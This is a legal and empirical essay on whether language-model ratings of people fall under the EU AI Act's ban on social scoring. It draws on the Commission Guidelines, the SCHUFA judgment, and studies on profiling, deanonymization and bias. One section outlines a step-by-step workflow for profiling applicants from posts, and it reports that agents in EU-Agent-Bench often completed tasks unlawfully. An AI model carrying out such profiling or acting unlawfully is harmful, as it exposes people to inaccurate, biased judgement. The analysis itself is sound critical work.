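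The Commission considers "personality characteristics" to be in principle synonymous with "personal characteristics". Genicot sees no reason to equate them and considers personal characteristics the wider term. The idea of personality characteristics comes from psychology, where researchers have tried since the nineteenth century to sort people by aptitude and temperament. Lenders now use it too. The company LenddoEFL offers credit assessments based on personality and behaviour for people with little or no credit history. A 2013 study that Genicot cites used Facebook likes to predict people's intelligence, sexual orientation and scores on the "Big Five", a standard set of personality dimensions.

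Genicot is probably right about the language. An address is a personal characteristic but not a personality trait, and lawmakers who use two terms normally mean different things by them. For social scoring the disagreement has no practical effect, since either kind of characteristic is enough. It could matter for the ban on crime prediction in point (d), which mentions "personality traits and characteristics" but not personal characteristics. The Commission wants the two provisions interpreted consistently. If "personality" meant "personal" there too, predicting a crime from somebody's age and address would count as assessing their personality.

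### Known, inferred and predicted characteristics

If a forum message mentioned that the applicant lost a job last spring, the job loss would be a known characteristic. The label "impulsive" would be an inferred characteristic, and the prediction that the applicant "will probably leave within a year" would be a predicted one.

These categories do not suit language models very well. The European Commission describes predicted characteristics as estimates that are less than fully accurate, which fits nearly everything a language model concludes about a person, including "impulsive". Known characteristics depend on what somebody gave the system, and not strictly on what is true. If the recruiter adds a colleague's rumour that the applicant drinks, the drinking becomes "known" on a literal reading. The Commission says only that such information is verifiable "in most cases".

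Amnesty International Nederland and its partners argue that the distinction has no legal consequences. They compare it to the term "race", which treaties describe through overlapping words such as colour and descent without anyone needing to separate them. This is correct for deciding whether the ban applies, because all three kinds of characteristic count equally.

The Commission instead uses the distinction to point out that the kind of data can affect how accurate and fair the scoring is, particularly when the processing is opaque or the information is hard to verify. A rejection that relied on the lost job would therefore be easier to defend than one that relied on "impulsive". The company could check the job loss with the former employer, but no record would settle whether the person is impulsive.

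### Genicot's argument that almost every rating qualifies

Genicot uses the breadth of these terms to argue that almost any AI-based rating of a person meets this part of the definition. The argument has four steps:

1. "Personal characteristic" has no definition in the Act and seems to cover any information that relates to an individual.
2. It may be even wider than "personal data", a term the Court of Justice already interprets very broadly, because the person need not be identifiable.
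3. So practically all data about people can serve as the basis for a social score.
4. It is therefore hard to imagine an AI-based score of an individual that falls outside the definition.

Genicot tests the definition on ordinary credit scoring, which fits it exactly because it evaluates people on characteristics such as income, age and family situation. Lawmakers presumably had in mind systems that assess people's morality, integrity or trustworthiness, but their wording is not limited to those. The drafting history supports Genicot on this point, since the 2021 proposal contained the word "trustworthiness" and lawmakers removed it.

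One could object that the word "social" then means nothing. Genicot accepts that it is hard to see what makes such scoring social, and answers that a score becomes social through its use. The same credit score can be lawful when a bank uses it for a loan and prohibited when an employer uses it to choose staff. This does not quite match the claim that almost every rating already meets the definition, because a rating cannot be a social score from the start and also become one later. Either way, the definition excludes very little, so the conditions about worse treatment have to separate lawful scoring from prohibited scoring.

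The European Commission comes close to this view. It calls the scope of the ban broad and expects many scoring practices to fall outside it because they don't meet the later conditions. But Genicot shared a draft of the article in August 2024 with the AI Office staff working on the Guidelines, and states that the Guidelines reproduced some of its statements directly. Both texts explain, in almost identical words, that the treatment must be the consequence of the score and the score its cause. The overlap shows that officials found parts of the analysis convincing, but a court should not count the two texts as separate readings that reached the same result.

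Genicot's argument also leaves out one of the ban's requirements, because it paraphrases the definition without the words "over a certain period of time". Those words could exclude many ratings.

### Over a certain period of time

The European Commission applies the words "over a certain period of time" to the data, although the grammar of Article 5 ties them to the evaluation. The choice makes a difference for some common uses of language models:

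| Use | If the data must span a period | If the evaluating must last for a period |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt about one email | Not met | Not met |
| One prompt about five years of posts | Met | Not met |
| A question to a chatbot that remembers six months of remarks about a person | Met | Unclear |
| An agent that updates a file on a person for months | Met | Met |

Recital 31 supports the Commission's reading, because it places the words "over certain periods of time" after the behaviour and characteristics, where they more naturally describe the information. A court can use a recital to choose between two meanings of an unclear phrase. The Commission's reading also makes more sense in practice, since five years of posts reveal as much about a person whether a model reads them in ten seconds or an official reads them over a month.

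Whether the ban covers a rating based on a single document depends on the document's content. A rating based on one email about a late delivery would normally fall outside the ban, because the data come from "a very specific individual context". A CV can cover twenty years of somebody's life, but nearly all of it concerns work. The Commission does not explain whether the length of time or the focus on work matters more.

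It also sets no minimum period. Its only example is a migration authority that watches refugee camps with cameras and motion sensors to evaluate whether particular people might try to abscond. The example requires data that "spans a period of time" but doesn't specify days or months. If an afternoon of messages were enough, the condition would exclude almost nothing.

Some chatbots keep notes from earlier conversations and use them in later ones. A team leader might complain to such a chatbot in March that a colleague was late, mention an argument in June, and ask in September whether to trust the colleague with a budget. The answer can draw on six months of information that nobody collected in order to evaluate the colleague. On the Commission's reading, the condition is probably met once the chatbot uses those notes to judge the colleague. Storing the remarks alone would not be enough,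 because storing information is neither evaluating nor classifying.

The clearest case is an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, that keeps working over time. A letting agency could have an agent check a tenant's messages, payments and public posts every week and revise a note on how reliable the tenant seems. Both the data and the evaluation then extend over time. An agent that collects ten years of public posts in ten minutes and then stops is in the same position as the single prompt about five years of posts.

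The Commission adds that authorities should consider all the circumstances, so that nobody can circumvent the condition. A company might try to circumvent it by having a model rate each email as it arrives, so that each rating concerns one message on one day. If the company then averages a year of these ratings, the average covers a year of behaviour, which an authority would miss if it looked only at the individual ratings.

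### Customer ratings and scores of organisations

A driver's average star rating is not usually a social score, even though the passengers who rate the driver are evaluating a person. The European Commission treats ratings such as those of drivers and accommodation hosts on online platforms as sums of individual human scores that need not involve AI. Genicot similarly distinguishes adding up customers' preferences from estimating how somebody will probably behave. The ban can apply if somebody combines the ratings with other information and an AI system analyses them to evaluate the driver.

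A language model makes this line harder to draw. A platform could use one to assess, from a driver's 300 written reviews, whether passengers can trust the driver. On a literal reading, the ratings have not been combined with "other information", because the model uses only customer reviews. But it weighs the complaints and infers the driver's character from them, rather than adding up the reviews. The Commission's reason for excluding ratings, that they are mere aggregation, does not apply here, and an authority would have good grounds to treat the answer as an evaluation.

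The ban protects people, so scoring a company or another organisation normally falls outside it, even if the score affects individuals indirectly. The Commission's example is a score that determines a municipality's funding and so affects all its residents. An organisation's score is no longer excluded if it combines evaluations of the organisation's members and directly affects them. For example, the ban could apply if a model rated a school by analysing its pupils' posts and the pupils lost places on an exchange programme because of the rating.

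The exclusion is also weak for very small businesses, because the Commission limits it to evaluations that do not rest on the behaviour or characteristics of individuals. When a customer asks a chatbot whether a one-person plumbing company is reliable, the answer will mostly be about the plumber.

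## What can language models infer about people, and how reliably?

Researchers were inferring personal traits from online behaviour well before modern chatbots existed. In *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used the Facebook likes and questionnaire answers of about 58,000 volunteers. They condensed some 55,000 likes into 100 components, as *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes, and trained a statistical model to predict traits from those components. Given one gay and one heterosexual man, the model could tell which was which 88 percent of the time. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested nine language models without training them for the task. The researchers took 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, worked out by hand the users'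 age, sex, location, income and four other attributes where they could, and asked the models to do the same. GPT-4 gave the same answer as the researchers 85.5 percent of the time. It concluded that one user lived in Melbourne from a remark about waiting for a "hook turn" at an intersection, a manoeuvre drivers use there. The researchers' own answers were careful guesses that no Reddit user had confirmed, so the 85.5 percent figure measures agreement with skilled readers.

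### Building a profile without training a model

Kosinski's method needed thousands of people who had shared both their likes and their questionnaire answers. Staab's needed only text and a prompt, so the hiring company could copy it in an afternoon. To profile the applicant who posted in an online forum for two years, it would take these steps:

1. **Collect the text.** A recruiter copies the messages by hand, or a program fetches them from the platform. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built a system called AutoProfiler that fetched posts from Reddit and Twitter and read them ten at a time.
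2. **Write a prompt.** A typical prompt defines the traits, adds the dated posts and asks for a rating of each trait from 1 to 7. It needs no examples of correctly rated people.
3. **Ask for structured output.** The company tells the model to fill in fixed fields so that a program can read the answer. AutoProfiler's fields are the type of attribute, its value, a confidence score from 1 to 5 and the evidence. An entry might read "reliability, low, 4", followed by the message that supports it.
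4. **Store the result.** The program saves the entry under the applicant's name, where the company can sort it and compare it with others.
5. **Update it.** When new messages appear, the program sends them to the model with the existing profile and asks it to add, correct or remove entries.

With GPT-4, AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds and cost about 59 cents per person, while a human profiler needed about an hour. Steps 3 to 5 also improve the result. When Du and colleagues had a model read public figures' tweets without the other steps, GPT-4 could name the person from the model's notes in 72 percent of cases. The full procedure raised this to 92 percent.

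Chatbots that remember earlier conversations already build such profiles of their own users. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that ChatGPT had saved over 95 percent of its notes, which OpenAI calls memories, without an explicit request. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that 28 percent of the memories in its sample contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 52 percent contained psychological information about the user. Since these notes mostly describe the account holder, they matter more for a company's own staff than for its applicants.

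A profile that calls a job applicant "impulsive" can go wrong in three ways. The applicant may not be impulsive, impulsive people may do the job as well as anyone else, or the model may use the word more readily for some groups than for others.

### Facts about a person

Language models are good at working out facts about people. AutoProfiler inferred an average of 86 attributes per person that it rated 4 or 5 for confidence from the posts of 250 active Reddit users. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 1,000 attributes and accepted every one rated 4 or 5. They did not know who the users were, so they could check the attributes only against the posts.

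Du and colleagues knew more about the 220 people in their Twitter test, who were public figures, academic researchers and doctoral students. Six models got between 82 and 91 percent of attributes right, even though the researchers had masked names, places, organisations and numbers in the tweets. The researchers checked the academics' attributes by hand against public web pages, but for the public figures they relied on GPT-4's knowledge, which is a weaker check.

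Their third test used 300 invented profiles with known correct answers from the SynthPAI dataset. AutoProfiler running on GPT-5 got 78.9 percent of incomes and 97.5 percent of occupations right. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) warns that many tests of this kind use clean text written to contain sensitive facts, while real posts are messy and often reveal nothing. Du and colleagues replaced a tenth of each invented person's comments with somebody else's, and accuracy fell only slightly. Even so, the Twitter results are better evidence of what a company could do.

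A recruiter usually has an applicant's name and CV, but may not know that the applicant posts in a forum under a pseudonym. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether models can find such an account. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for the same people among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. Models summarised each account, a search selected the 100 most similar accounts, and stronger models then picked one and checked it. When the threshold was set so that 99 percent of the reported matches were correct, the method found 45.1 percent of the people. An older technique without language models found 0.1 percent.

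Agents with web access can also identify the person behind an online account. Lermen and colleagues gave such agents descriptions of 338 Hacker News users. The agents named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of one to four dollars per user.

These users had all linked to their LinkedIn pages themselves, and the researchers removed the links for the test. People who try to stay anonymous are probably harder to find. Lermen and colleagues argue that a cautious method should make no more wrong guesses about ordinary users than it did in their tests. But everybody in the LinkedIn test had an account to find. Many job applicants have no account on the forum being searched, so any match for them is wrong, and the company would be judging them on a stranger's messages.

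### Character

Personality is harder to check than a home town. Researchers usually compare a model's guesses with scores from a questionnaire that people fill in about themselves. The questionnaire measures the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers report a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if the guesses have no relation to the questionnaire scores and 1 if the two line up perfectly.

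To make *r* more concrete, suppose a model only classifies people as above or below average on a trait. If the model's scores and the questionnaire's scores both follow a bell curve, the two will agree in a share of cases equal to 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. Random guessing would agree in half of cases.

*Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports the test closest to the hiring example. Marengo, Montag and Settanni gave two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italians to Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Even after averaging both models, both years and ten repeated runs, they found correlations between 0.13 and 0.23.

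*Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 518 American adults, including firefighters, students and patients. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 mini without further training, the best correlation with participants' own personality scores was 0.158. They then trained GPT-4.1 mini further on four fifths of the interviews, paired with those scores, and tested it on the rest. This raised the correlation to 0.718 for conscientiousness but did not improve it for openness. To do the same, a company would need both text and questionnaire answers from hundreds of people.

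The best results from prompting alone come from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026). Participants recorded whatever was on their minds or kept daily video diaries. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, seven commercial models were given the words and asked to answer personality questions as each person would. Averaged across models, these answers agreed with the participants' own at least as well as answers from someone who knows the person usually do.

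*Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) gives that result as *r* = 0.42 and reports *r* = 0.75 for its own test. In that test, language models wrote life stories to fit given personality scores, and other models guessed the scores from the stories. Because the stories were synthetic, the higher correlation may simply reflect one model's ability to recognise how another portrays, for example, an anxious person.

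| Text | Method | *r* | Right side of average, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts of 1,214 Italians | Prompting two models | 0.13 to 0.23 | 54 to 57 |
| Interviews with 518 Americans | Prompting GPT-5 mini | −0.09 to 0.16 | 47 to 55 |
| The same interviews | GPT-4.1 mini after further training | −0.14 to 0.72 | 46 to 75 |
| Recorded thoughts and diaries | Prompting seven models | 0.42 | 64 |
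| Life stories written by models | Prompting | 0.75 | 77 |

A correlation of 0.42 is respectable. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* found the same average correlation when models rated mental health symptoms from diaries, and ratings by people's friends, relatives and clinicians agree with people's own only slightly better, at 0.43 to 0.45. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their prompting results were worse partly because Wright's participants could talk freely. The models also differ. GPT-5 mini is small, and larger models may do better.

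The hiring company has only forum messages, which are more like Facebook posts than diaries or interviews. Low conscientiousness is the closest Big Five trait to impulsiveness, which is not itself one of the five, and Marengo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 for conscientiousness. Predictions that accurate would correctly place about 55 applicants in 100 above or below average. Correcting for the imprecision of short questionnaires raises the correlation to 0.23, or 57 in 100.

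Employers who want better results than plain prompting gives have to customise the model. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compared ways of scoring written personality assessments for organisations and found that plain prompting did worst. Before language models, the usual approach was to train a model on people's online activity together with their questionnaire scores. A meta-analysis summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 for that approach.

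Conversations with a chatbot also contain some information about personality. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained a small language model to sort the users into three classes for each trait. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports a highest accuracy of 60 percent. For extraversion, the model improved on the baseline by 44 percent (a relative gain, not percentage points) on conversations about relationships and personal reflection. This method again needs training data, so the results are little evidence of what an employer could learn by pasting an employee's chats into a chatbot.

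### Whether the trait predicts conduct

A questionnaire score reflects what people say about themselves. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe their results as predictions of self-reported scores, not direct measurements of personality. A model's prediction that differs from the questionnaire score could in principle be right, for instance about somebody who wrongly believes they are well organised.

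Comparing the model's ratings with what people do would help settle this. Wright and colleagues made some of these comparisons and found that the models' scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health. That is good evidence that the scores capture something real, but these outcomes are still quite different from punctuality or honesty with money.

The hiring company also has to infer the trait from the text and then job performance from the trait, and each step loses information. Suppose conscientiousness had a correlation of 0.3 with good work, and the model's rating had a correlation of 0.17 with conscientiousness. If the rating contained no other information about work, its correlation with good work would be 0.3 × 0.17, or about 0.05. At that level, the rating would correctly place about 52 in 100 applicants above or below average, compared with 50 by chance.

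### Stability

Repeating the question would not reveal that a model's personality ratings are inaccurate, because the models give much the same answer each time. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, ran GPT-4o mini three times on the same interviews. Agreement between its Big Five ratings ranged from 0.81 to 1.00, where 1 means identical ratings. Yet none of the three models they tested for accuracy had a correlation above 0.27 with what the participants reported.

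Asking a second chatbot does not help much either. In the Facebook study, the two models' ratings of extraversion had a correlation of 0.83 with each other but only 0.23 with people's own answers. The ratings changed more when Marengo and colleagues used posts from a different year, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.60 between one year and the next, depending on the trait. So an applicant's result depends partly on which year's posts the recruiter uses.

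The type of text may matter too. The models that read Facebook posts rated people as less agreeable and conscientious than those people rated themselves. The models in the 2025 study by Zhu, Jin and Coifman read interviews and gave too many high scores on the same two traits. The studies used different models and questionnaires, so the text may not be the only cause. Still, a company should not compare scores inferred from one applicant's forum posts with scores inferred from another's interview transcript.

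There is less evidence on the effect of rewording the question. Asking GPT-5 mini to reason step by step before rating someone barely changed its accuracy, but its accuracy was so low that this is weak evidence about whether individual ratings changed.

### Trust ratings and bias

Trust is closer than the Big Five to what the recruiter asked about. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, ran 43,200 simulations in which five models from OpenAI and Google decided how far to trust an invented person. The models rated a senior manager, chose the size of a loan or a donation, and decided how many days to travel with a guide and how long to leave children with a babysitter. The researchers varied the person's competence, kindness, integrity, age, gender and religion. They also put the same scenarios to 1,000 people.

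The models' ratings shifted in the expected direction, but more than people's did. Describing the manager as competent instead of incompetent raised the models' ratings by an average of 3.58 points and people's by 1.57. The larger shift doesn't necessarily mean that models are more discerning than people, because the researchers wrote the descriptions to signal these traits, and a real applicant's messages are much less clear.

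Gender, age and religion also changed the results. Most models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman. Describing the applicant as Jewish rather than Christian added between $2,000 and $14,000 to the loan, depending on the model. Being 60 instead of 20 added as much as $1,700 to a donation. The researchers found little bias in the manager and babysitter scenarios. A company that tested its chatbot on one kind of question could therefore miss a bias that appears with another kind.

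The human participants showed weaker and less consistent biases than the models, but the study could have missed smaller human biases because it split 1,000 participants across five scenarios, leaving few in each. Lerman and Dover also acknowledge that different prompts could have given different results. The study is good evidence that models treat groups differently, but it can't show whether a trust score is correct, because the people being rated were invented.

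A company could test a model for gender bias by changing only an applicant's name and pronouns and asking the model again. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) used this design with 14 models and six pairs of invented employee profiles. The test works less well on forum messages, because the writing itself can reveal the person's sex. GPT-4 inferred sex correctly for 97.8 percent of the labelled Reddit users without seeing their names, so a model could still treat women differently after a recruiter removed their names.

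### What defences achieve

Removing identifying details from text gives only partial protection. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial anonymiser that deletes places, names, ages and dates, and GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86 to 55 percent. The anonymiser worked best on the easiest cases, where users had stated a fact outright. Accuracy on those fell from 85 to 44 percent, compared with a fall from 69 to 62 percent on the hardest cases, where the clues were indirect. *Beyond PII* (2025) likewise found that such tools catch a city's name but not a description of its landmarks.

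Rewriting works better. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* trained models to rephrase people's questions to a chatbot. Over 94 percent of the rephrased questions could no longer be used to attribute sensitive information to the user, and their meaning stayed about the same. But this protects people only from the chatbot they are using, so it cannot help an applicant whose messages have been public for two years.

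Refusals protected people even less in 2023, when models from different companies refused between 0 and 10.7 percent of Staab's requests. Google's models refused most often, but many of those refusals concerned comments about subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different filter. More recently, when Lermen and colleagues asked an agent to identify 33 scientists from redacted interviews, it refused or gave no answer in 22 cases and named nine correctly. Open models, which a company can run without any provider's oversight, can also profile people. In AutoProfiler's Twitter test, Llama 3 gathered enough information to identify 86 percent of the public figures.

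Telling a model to obey the law may not change much either. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models ordinary office tasks that could be completed lawfully or unlawfully, in areas such as data protection and discrimination. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55 percent of runs, and adding the relevant EU legislation to its instructions made a negligible difference. None of the tasks tested social scoring, and newer models may do better. But a company would have little reason to expect that telling its chatbot to follow the AI Act in the prompt would work.

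## When does a score lead to worse treatment?

A chatbot may judge people's character barely better than chance, but the ban can apply whether its judgement is right or wrong, because point (c) concerns the treatment the score causes, which must be detrimental or unfavourable. If the hiring company rates an applicant "low trust" and then learns that the applicant has already taken another job, the score has caused no such treatment.

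### Unfavourable and detrimental treatment

The European Commission distinguishes *unfavourable* from *detrimental* treatment. Treatment is unfavourable if someone fares worse than other people, even if no particular harm follows, as when a system singles people out for extra fraud inspections. It is detrimental only if the person suffers some harm, such as losing a job interview because of a score. If an applicant must instead send two extra references, the treatment is unfavourable even if the company eventually hires them.

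Either kind is enough, so the threshold is low. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, in points (a) and (b), require "significant harm" or a reasonable likelihood of it, but point (c) has no such wording. The treatment also does not have to be discrimination in the legal sense. A company that rejected all applicants who post after midnight might not break discrimination law, which protects only certain groups, but it would still treat them less favourably than others.

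The European Commission reasons that preferential treatment for some people, such as through employment support programmes or priority for housing, implies less favourable treatment for the rest. The hiring company therefore could not defend itself by saying that it penalised nobody and only invited the ten highest-rated applicants, because with only ten interviews to give, inviting one applicant meant leaving out another.

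Favouring some people less clearly disadvantages others when there is enough for everyone. The Commission discusses an online shop that offers faster returns to customers who buy a lot and return little. It places the shop outside the ban because the advantage is justified and proportionate and other customers keep the standard process. Since the Commission relies on proportionality, it seems to accept that the other customers receive less favourable treatment.

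### How much the score has to matter

The score need not be the only cause. A company can combine it with human judgement and still break the ban, but the European Commission requires the AI to play a "sufficiently important role". It uses this phrase for two links in the chain, and either can fail:

- **From the AI's output to the score.** This link may fail for the recruiter who also spoke to three former employers before choosing two stars.
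- **From the score to the decision.** The chatbot answers "reliability 0.34", but the recruiter rejects the applicant for lacking a driving licence that the job requires. The score exists and changed nothing.

Neither the Act nor the Guidelines specifies how important the score must be for the ban to apply. Genicot argues that it should play a "decisive role", and that the ban is less likely to apply when the score is one element among many. That seems stricter than the Commission's phrase. For example, a score worth a third of the points in a selection is plainly important, but it decides only the close cases.

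The organisation that produces the score can also be different from the one that acts on it. The Commission gives the example of a public authority that obtains a creditworthiness score from a specialised company. To support this reading, the Commission cites the judgment about the credit agency SCHUFA, the leading case on when a score amounts to a decision.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA sells its scores to lenders. A woman identified in court papers as OQ applied for a loan, and the lender refused after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score, which Genicot gives as 85.96 percent, and described its method in broad terms. It would not disclose the factors it used or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made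 the decisions about contracts.

She complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU decided it in December 2023.

The main provision in the case was Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which in principle prohibits decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Wiesbaden court asked whether SCHUFA's calculation was already such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court worried that a negative answer would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender would not know how the score was calculated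 and so could not explain it.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) answered yes, in three steps:

1. "Decision" is a broad term, and it can include the result of calculating somebody's creditworthiness.
2. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and SCHUFA produced the scores automatically.
3. The score affected people significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that too low a score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

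The judges concluded that producing a score is itself the decision when the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit. Otherwise, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another formally grant or refuse the credit.

The result depended on how lenders used the score. According to a comment in Verfassungsblog (2023), the hard question was whether a score could be a decision at all, and to answer it the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of the lenders' practice. The same score of 85.96 percent could be a decision if a bank refuses everyone below a cut-off, but only information if the bank looks at it last.

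### What carries over to the ban

The central step of the judgment was to treat the score as a decision, because Article 22 applies only to decisions. The ban does not need that step. Point (c) requires only that the score led to worse treatment, so it can apply even when a person makes the decision. Point (c) also lacks Article 22's word "solely", and Genicot concludes that this allows a broader reading.

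Genicot illustrates the difficulty of Article 22 with an automated system that picks out people it suspects of welfare fraud, whom officials then inspect. It is hard to say whether the outcome is solely automated, since officials carry out the inspection. This hardly matters under the ban, because the Commission counts being singled out for inspection as unfavourable treatment, and the system's output caused it, whatever the officials find.

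For the same reason, the ban should not require that a score change the outcome in "almost all cases". In the judgment, that was enough to make the score itself a decision. A score that changes the outcome in half of cases might not meet that standard but could still have led to worse treatment.

The judgment is most useful for assessing whoever produces the score. If a background-check firm has a chatbot rate applicants and sells the ratings to the hiring company as a document, the firm uses the AI system and the company only reads the result. The Article does not say who must treat the person badly, so the firm could break the ban through its customer's decision. It could not rely on SCHUFA's argument that customers make the decisions, because the CJEU did not accept it.

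This could be harsh on a firm whose customer uses a rating in a way the firm never expected. Genicot considers only the practical consequences, not the producer's intention. But the Commission holds each party to its own responsibilities, so a court might find that the firm broke the ban only if it could have foreseen the use. It is less clear whether the hiring company would also break the ban, since it may not have used an AI system itself.

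Article 22 of the GDPR has exceptions, for example for explicit consent, but the ban on social scoring has none. A prohibited score is still unlawful even if an applicant ticks a box agreeing to the rating.

### Two hundred flags

These invented figures show how an authority might judge whether a score mattered enough. The hiring company receives 1,000 applications. A chatbot reads the applicants' public posts and flags 200 people as unreliable. Staff review every file and can overturn any flag. In one version they overturn 4 flags, and in the other 90. In both versions, they reject 40 of the 800 unflagged applicants.

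| | Staff overturn 4 flags | Staff overturn 90 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged applicants rejected | 196 of 200 (98%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Other applicants rejected | 40 of 800 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Difference | 93 points | 50 points |

With only 4 flags overturned, a flag almost always decides the outcome, much as a low SCHUFA score did. The overturn rate alone doesn't show whether staff reviewed the files properly, because careful reviewers who agree with the chatbot and careless ones who click "confirm" produce the same number. The company could therefore reply that its staff examined each file and agreed with the chatbot. That is hard to believe here, because chatbots judge character from social media posts only slightly better than chance, so independent reviewers would be unlikely to agree with them 98 percent of the time.

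The staff overturned 90 flags, so they are clearly thinking for themselves. The company would point out that 55 percent is far from "almost all cases". But flagged applicants were eleven times as likely to be rejected as other applicants. This could be because the flags influenced the staff, or because the chatbot detected something the staff would have noticed anyway.

The company could test how much the flags matter by hiding them from reviewers for a random half of the files. If reviewers rejected 52 percent of the flagged applicants without seeing the flags, compared with 55 percent when they saw them, the flags would have added only 3 percentage points, and the score would hardly have mattered. If they rejected 8 percent without the flags, the flags would account for 47 of every 55 rejections. A company that has never run such a test will struggle to show that its score was unimportant,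 and an authority could reasonably treat the score as important enough to have led to the worse treatment.

The total can also hide differences between groups. Suppose that 100 of the flagged applicants are men and 100 are women, and that the staff overturn 80 of the men's flags and 10 of the women's. The total overturned is still 90, but for women the flag led to rejection nine times out of ten. *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), summarises replies on human involvement in automated decisions. According to PPC Land, organisations described reviewers who follow the algorithm for some groups and use their own judgement for others. They also said that meaningful human involvement is impossible when an algorithm relies on data and processes that people cannot understand. This largely applies to a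 chatbot that labels an applicant "unreliable".

### How strongly people rely on scores

Experiments suggest that people respond strongly to a score once they see it. Authorities should therefore be sceptical when a recruiter accused of following a chatbot says, as recruiters often will, that the score was only one impression among many. In *The influence of trust score on cooperative behavior*, Shalin (2019) studied small groups playing a game in which one player decides how much to entrust to another. Some players saw a trust score for their partner, and the score predicted well how the first player behaved.

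Respondents to the Dutch social scoring consultation cited research on over-reliance in which transparency increased people's trust in the procedure. PPC Land does not name that research, but its description fits an experiment that Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags describe in *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation*. The experiment had results from 148 people, most of them students, at a laboratory in Munich.

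Participants played many rounds in groups of four, in changing pairs. In each pair, both players received 10 units of money. The first could send any part of theirs to the second, who received double that amount and chose how much to return. A scoring system took points from players who returned too little and gave everyone a grade from A to E. First players could look up their partner's grade before sending anything. In some groups, players also knew their own points and how points translated into grades, while in others they knew only their own grade. A third set had no scores and received only reminders to be fair.

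Transparency helped overall. First players sent an average of 7.92 units when the scoring was transparent and 6.41 when it was not. Groups with transparent scoring also earned more and shared the earnings more equally. But players with poor grades lost out. Under the transparent system, people sent 6.71 units less to a partner graded C than to one graded A, compared with 3.51 less under the opaque system. The most anyone could send was 10 units, so players graded C under the transparent system lost most of the trust they could have received.

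The scores also had an advantage. In the groups without scores, people's trust varied with their own age and ethnic background. Loefflad and colleagues found no systematic effect of such characteristics on trust when people could look up a grade.

"Over-reliance" may be too strong a term here. The grade recorded how the partner had behaved in the same game, so it made sense to use it. A chatbot's trust score is not that kind of record, so relying on it as heavily would be a mistake. Another experiment with social credit scores is more relevant because the scores gave people biased impressions of their partners that persisted even when the partners' behaviour contradicted them. None of these experiments tested recruiters or scores from language models, so they show that scores tend to influence people, but not how much a particular recruiter relied on one.

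### Systems that are merely capable of causing harm

Proving influence is difficult, but the European Commission's reading makes proof less necessary. The Commission considers that a causal link can exist before any harm happens, as long as the system is intended to cause the harm or is "capable of" causing it. The Commission's reason is that the ban also covers placing a system on the market, which happens before anyone can have been harmed.

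Taken literally, the phrase would cover nearly every general-purpose system, because any chatbot can rate a person on request and somebody could always act on the rating. A chatbot would meet the causal condition on release, even if nobody ever used it to judge people.

The Commission cannot mean that. It expects providers to build in safeguards against misuse and to restrict misuse in their terms, which would be pointless if selling the system were already illegal. It also advises interpreting the bans narrowly. The Commission's own wording provides a stronger argument. In its discussion of causation, it writes that the AI system must be "capable", but in its list of the ban's conditions, it applies that word to the score and separately requires that the system be "intended or used for" evaluating people. A chatbot that has rated nobody has produced no score, and its provider did not intend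 it for rating, so it does not meet those conditions.

The phrase makes sense for a purpose-built product. If a company sells a city a program that ranks residents by trustworthiness and recommends whose benefits to cut, an authority should be able to act before the city cuts anyone's benefits, because the program's purpose makes that harm likely. A court could consistently accept the Commission's reading for such products and reject it for chatbots.

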